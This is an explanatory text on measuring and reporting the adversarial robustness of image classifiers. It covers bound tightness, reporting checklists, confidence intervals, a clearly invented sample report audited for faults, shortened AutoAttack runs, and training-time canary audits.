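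The calculated value is often much too high. Suppose the right class has a score of 3a, the only other class has a score of 2a, and a permitted change to the image can set a anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. The right class always scores at least 0.3 higher. But a simple verifier that bounds each score separately calculates that the right class could fall to 0.9 and the other could rise to 1.2, so it cannot prove that the image is robust. Those two scores can't occur together, because the first requires a to be 0.3 and the second requires it to be 0.6. In a deep network, such errors can build up from layer to layer.

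Exact methods avoid this, but Liang and colleagues note that they work only for small problems and certain kinds of network. According to Croce and colleagues, lower bounds often underestimate robustness considerably, especially for networks trained without certification. RobustBench therefore accepts verified models but ranks them by attack results.

When training does include certification, the two bounds can nearly meet. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy lies between these figures, and only 64 of the 10,000 test images are neither proven robust nor successfully attacked. A weaker attack, APGD with cross-entropy alone, reduced accuracy only to 95.32%, which overstates robust accuracy by 1.36 to 2.00 percentage points.

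## Reporting a result, and judging someone else's

A useful report gives readers enough detail to check the number of successes and rerun the attack. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues cover much of what to include, and later papers cover most of the rest.

| What to publish | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Threat model: distance, ε, pixel scale, the attacker's goal and knowledge | Decide which changed images count |
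| Clean accuracy, number of test images and how the evaluator drew them | Convert success rates into robust accuracy |
| Raw and valid successes, as counts | See how many successes used forbidden changes |
| Violation rate and tolerance | Judge how much of the search took place outside the limit |
| Every attack setting, the library version, and how the evaluator chose the settings | Rerun the attack and spot unsuitable defaults |
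| Forward and backward passes per image | Compare the effort behind two results |
| Worst case for each image over all attacks | Get the tightest upper bound the attacks support |
| Robustness curve | Compare models at other budgets and notice failed attacks |
| Confidence interval and what it covers | Separate real differences from chance |
| Model, code and saved examples | Check each success without repeating the search |

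How the evaluator chose the settings matters because it shows how far they adapted the attack to the defence. Reporting the worst case for each image across all attacks prevents a common confusion, where each of two defences looks better under a different attack. Carlini and colleagues also prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long table of near-duplicates.

The published model should be the one the evaluator attacked, and it should come with a simple script that classifies one image using the full defence. Carlini and colleagues mention a team that re-examined defences from a 2018 conference and spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Ten thousand adversarial CIFAR-10 images saved in 8-bit form take up only about 31 megabytes, and a reader can check each with one distance calculation and one forward pass.

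### Where the guidelines differ

The 2019 checklist has no item for a violation rate, a confidence interval or saved examples. Omitting the violation rate matters little for PGD, which projects after every step, but it could hide most of the problem with an attack like Fast-LPA.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ask for a plot of accuracy against ε, which Carlini and colleagues also recommend, and a second plot of accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. Dong and colleagues consider a defence more resistant if its accuracy reaches zero after 100 steps instead of ten. Carlini and colleagues use the second plot only to check that the attack has converged, because few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. They have the better argument when the attacker has a copy of the model, but the second plot measures a real constraint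 on someone attacking a remote service that charges for or limits queries.

The papers also differ in how they use success rates. Azimi and colleagues report them in their initial benchmark but prefer to compare models by differences in robust accuracy, because a success rate over correctly classified images has a different denominator for each model. Dong and colleagues use both measures. They calculate the success rate of untargeted attacks over correctly classified images and that of targeted attacks over all images, so the two rates can differ even when the attacks succeed on the same number of images.

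Azimi and colleagues also ask for results by class and for several trained copies of each model. Results by class can reveal a defence that merely favours one answer, such as a classifier that labels every picture a cat and is therefore perfectly robust on pictures of cats.

### How uncertain the figure is

Suppose a model withstands the attack on 250 of 500 randomly drawn test images. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p of n images is

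$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} = 0.044$$

so the result is 50% plus or minus 4.4 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

| Test images | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 2,500 | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point |

The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. If none of 500 images survives, it gives a margin of zero, even though the true survival rate could be higher than zero. The Wilson interval, which *ARMOR++* uses for its success rates, runs from 0% to about 0.8% in this case. According to the submission checklist reproduced in *Frame the adversary*, researchers should avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate. They should also state which source of variation the bars cover and whether they show a standard deviation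 or a standard error.

An interval of this kind accounts only for the random choice of images. The attack may also have missed adversarial examples, so the true robust accuracy can be far below the interval's lower end.

Comparing two models on the same images requires a different calculation. Suppose one survives on 250 of the 500 images and the other on 235, a difference of 3 points. Their separate intervals overlap heavily, but the comparison depends only on the images where the models disagree. If the first model alone survives on 20 images and the second alone on 5, the margin is 1.9 points, so the difference is probably real. If those counts are 60 and 45, the difference is still 3 points, but the margin is 4.0, which is larger than the difference. McNemar's test, which *ARMOR++* also uses, works from these two counts, so a report that compares models should include them.

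A confidence interval for the success rate should be based on the number of images, because repeating the attack on the same images adds no new ones. *ARMOR++* runs each method with three random seeds, takes the majority result for each image, and counts each image once when calculating the interval. A majority vote suits a comparison of attack methods. For a bound on a deterministic model's robustness, the attack on an image should count as successful if any of the three runs succeeds.

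A claim about a training method also has to allow for variation between training runs. Azimi and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied between separately trained copies of the same model with a standard deviation of up to 4.2 points, about as much as the error from sampling 500 images. They therefore calculated their intervals by resampling both the images and the trained copies. In one set of 24 comparisons, three intervals excluded zero, while about 1.2 would be expected by chance. None of the three effects appeared on a second dataset, and Azimi and colleagues did not count them as real. A paper with many comparisons should either correct for their number, as *ARMOR++* does, or repeat the surprising ones.

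### Auditing a sample report

The report below is invented. It describes a defended CIFAR-10 classifier and contains several faults that a reviewer could find without running any code.

| Item | Reported value (invented) |
|---|---|
| Threat model | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255, pixels from 0 to 1, any wrong class, full knowledge of the model |
| Test images | 500, drawn at random from 10,000 |
| Clean accuracy | 430 of 500 (86.0%) |
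| Tolerance | Up to 0.001 beyond the limit for each pixel |
| Penalty attack, 100 steps, λ = 10 | 220 raw successes, 168 valid, 66 infeasible outputs |
| APGD, two losses, 100 steps each | 190 raw successes, 190 valid, no infeasible outputs |
| Cost of APGD | 130 passes per image on average |
| Either attack, image by image | 205 valid successes |
| Robust accuracy | 225 of 500 (45.0%), 95% interval 40.7% to 49.4% |
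| Robust accuracy at other budgets | 66.0% at 4/255, 47.0% at 16/255 |
| Comparison | 3 points better than an older defence (42.0%) |
| Published files | Model and code |

The threat model is nearly complete, but it leaves out whether the attacker must deliver ordinary 8-bit images. If so, the evaluator must round the examples and test them again. The test images and clean accuracy are fine, and they set the denominator at 430 for success rates and 500 for robust accuracy.

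The tolerance of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level, or 3% of ε. A reviewer should ask for a recount with a tolerance of one millionth, which might raise the violation rate and reduce the number of valid successes.

The penalty attack has a raw success rate of 51.2%, a valid rate of 39.1% and a violation rate of 15.3%. Of its 66 infeasible outputs, 52 fooled the model. The report legitimately counts all 52 as failures, but nobody seems to have projected them back into the feasible set and tested them again. If all 52 came from images now counted as robust and still fooled the model after projection, robust accuracy would fall from 45.0% to 34.6%. The report also gives no reason for setting λ to 10.

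The reported average of 130 passes per image for APGD doesn't fit its settings. Running two losses for 100 steps each takes 400 passes, counting forward and backward passes separately, and every image that survives needs all 400. APGD failed on 240 of the 430 images, so the average must be at least 240 × 400 / 430, or 223 passes. The authors may have counted only forward passes, which would make 130 plausible, or the software may have run fewer steps than they thought. Azimi and colleagues found that this happens in version 3.5.1 of the Torchattacks library, whose AutoAttack runs APGD for ten iterations instead of the standard 100.

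The combined count is arithmetically possible. However, the penalty attack added 15 successes to APGD's 190, so APGD missed permitted adversarial examples for at least 15 images, or 3 percentage points of robust accuracy. Both attacks may have missed others, so it would be sensible to run a stronger attack on the 225 survivors next. The confidence interval is correct for 225 out of 500, but it applies to accuracy under these two attacks, not to the model's true robustness.

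The clearest fault is that accuracy rises from 45% at 8/255 to 47% at 16/255, although a larger budget can only help the attacker. The attack at 16/255 failed on at least ten images for which the evaluator already had a valid adversarial example. Until someone explains this failure, the figure at 8/255 is also in doubt. It may still be a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but probably a loose one.

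The claimed improvement of 3 points has little support. If the older defence's 42% came from a different random sample of 500 images, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points. If both models were tested on the same images, the report should give the number that only one model classified correctly under attack. Carlini and colleagues would also ask whether 42% is the lowest accuracy anyone has since found for the older defence. Even if it is, the comparison may favour the new defence, because other researchers have had time to attack the older one but not the new one.

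Without the saved examples, the reviewer has to rerun the penalty attack just to test the 52 projections.

A claim to have broken a defence needs the same scrutiny. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) warns that adaptive evaluations can contain bugs too. Saved adversarial examples largely settle such disputes, because anyone can check whether they stay within the allowed limits and fool the original model. When a paper breaks several defences, it is harder to check whether failed attacks were left out. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* addressed this by reporting on every defence the team had initially selected, whatever the result.

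### Departures from a standard suite

A full AutoAttack run takes a lot of computation, so many evaluators shorten it. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes a new final layer for networks that others have already defended, and discloses the shortcuts in its evaluation. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Wang used a quarter of the test images, or 2,500, ran the attacks for 40 steps instead of 100, and left out FAB, AutoAttack's minimum-norm attack. Wang states that the resulting accuracies are about 0.5% higher than on RobustBench.

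Using fewer images widens the margin of error and can make the measured accuracy too high or too low. Leaving out an attack can only raise the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged, and shortening an attack usually does the same. The result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy for the images tested, but a looser one.

The 0.5-point difference is hard to interpret because it mixes the effect of the shortcuts with the effect of the choice of images. At 74% accuracy, the margin of error for 2,500 images is about 1.7 points, so the choice of images alone could explain the difference. Running the short and full suites on the same few hundred images would isolate the effect of the shortcuts.

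Wang argues that the discrepancy doesn't affect comparisons between models, since every model faced the same settings. This is reasonable for similar models, but the same shortcut can weaken an attack more on one model than on another. Wang's new layer switches abruptly between internal states, which Wang acknowledges misleads gradient attacks. The 0.5% figure presumably comes from the original networks, which have RobustBench entries, so it may understate the effect on the modified ones. Wang does attack two smoother stand-ins for the new layer and adds Square Attack. Together, these are a much better test than unmodified AutoAttack would be.

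Wang leaves out FAB because it is weaker than the other attacks and posed no threat to the models tested. Bartoldson and colleagues had made the same choice. Omitting FAB probably changes the result very little for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but it is riskier for an unusual defence, since FAB has sometimes succeeded where APGD failed. Wang also lists APGD with the DLR loss without saying whether it was the targeted version, which AutoAttack uses and which is usually stronger.

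The reported improvements on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 range from 0.4 to 5.6 points. An improvement of 0.4 points is a net gain of 10 images out of 2,500. If the old and new models disagreed on 100 images, the margin of error would be about 0.8 points, so this gain could easily be chance. A gain of 5.6 points, or 140 images, is far too large to be chance, although a stronger attack might still reduce it.

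The new layer also computes part of each class's reference point from the other images in the batch. An image's classification can therefore depend on those images, so a report on such a model should state the batch size and whether the attacker controls the whole batch.

### What an average leaves out

Robust accuracy does not show whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated in a vulnerable group of images. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, look for a model's weakest points by planting mislabelled images, called canaries, in its training data. Their main experiment on CIFAR-10 works as follows:

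1. Train a reference network, and find the wrong class with the highest score for each training image.
2. Estimate how far an attack within ε could reduce the lead of the correct class over that runner-up.
3. Take the 500 images with the lowest estimates, 1% of the training set, and replace their labels with the runner-up class. The pictures stay the same.
4. Train a new network on this data with adversarial training.
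5. Keep the canaries to which the new network assigns the false label, and run 20 steps of PGD to push each one back to its original, correct class.

If m is the lead and ∇m its gradient, the estimate in the second step is

$$s = m - \varepsilon \,\|\nabla m\|_1$$

With a lead of 0.9, a gradient norm of 40 and ε = 8/255, the estimate is 0.9 − 40 × 8/255 ≈ −0.35. A negative value suggests that a permitted change could erase the lead.

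The network learned 337 of the false labels (67.40%), and PGD restored the correct class for 307 of these (91.10%). On ordinary test images, PGD's success rate against the same network was only 36.82%. Jung and Szyller conclude that the canaries expose failures that standard evaluation largely misses.

The two percentages measure different things, however.

| | Ordinary attack success: 36.82% | Canary recovery: 91.10% |
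|---|---|---|
| Images | Test images that the network classifies correctly | Training images whose false label the network learned |
| Selection | None beyond correct classification | Lowest estimated leads in the training set |
| Effect of a success | A right answer becomes wrong | A wrong answer becomes right |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if the quantities behind them are comparable and each rate measures its quantity validly. Their example is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. More patients or a narrower confidence interval would not make the comparison valid. Their paper is about jailbreaks, but the same objection applies to comparing the 36.82% with the 91.10%.

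A control experiment by Jung and Szyller shows how much the selection matters. They matched each canary with an ordinary training image of the same class and a similar estimated lead, and left the ordinary image's label unchanged. The network assigned the runner-up class to 119 of these 500 images (23.80%). PGD restored the correct class for 99.16% of the 119, with smaller changes than the canaries needed. The high recovery rate therefore does not depend on false labels, because mistakes near a class boundary are easy to reverse. An ordinary evaluation would already count such images as errors.

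The recovery rate also depends on which false labels a network learns. With TRADES, another form of adversarial training, recovery was only 64.29%, but the network had learned 98.00% of its false labels. Measured over all 500 canaries, recovery was 63% for TRADES and 61% for the first network. Each defence also had its own set of canaries. The gap in recovery rates is therefore weak evidence that one defence is more robust, although Jung and Szyller take such gaps as a difference between defences that standard metrics don't show.

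The main result is stable, with recovery between 88.45% and 91.10% over three training runs. When images and false labels were chosen at random, recovery was 80%, but the network learned only 15 of those labels, so the interval is wide, from about 55% to 93%. Jung and Szyller state that their audit does not support conclusions about an average image.

An evaluator can look for a vulnerable group without planting false labels by ranking the correctly classified test images by the same estimated lead, attacking all of them, and reporting the success rate for the tenth with the smallest leads beside the overall rate. Both rates would then measure the same kind of failure. Results by class are even simpler to produce. An overall robust accuracy of 50% could mean 50% for every class, or 80% for lorries and 20% for cats.
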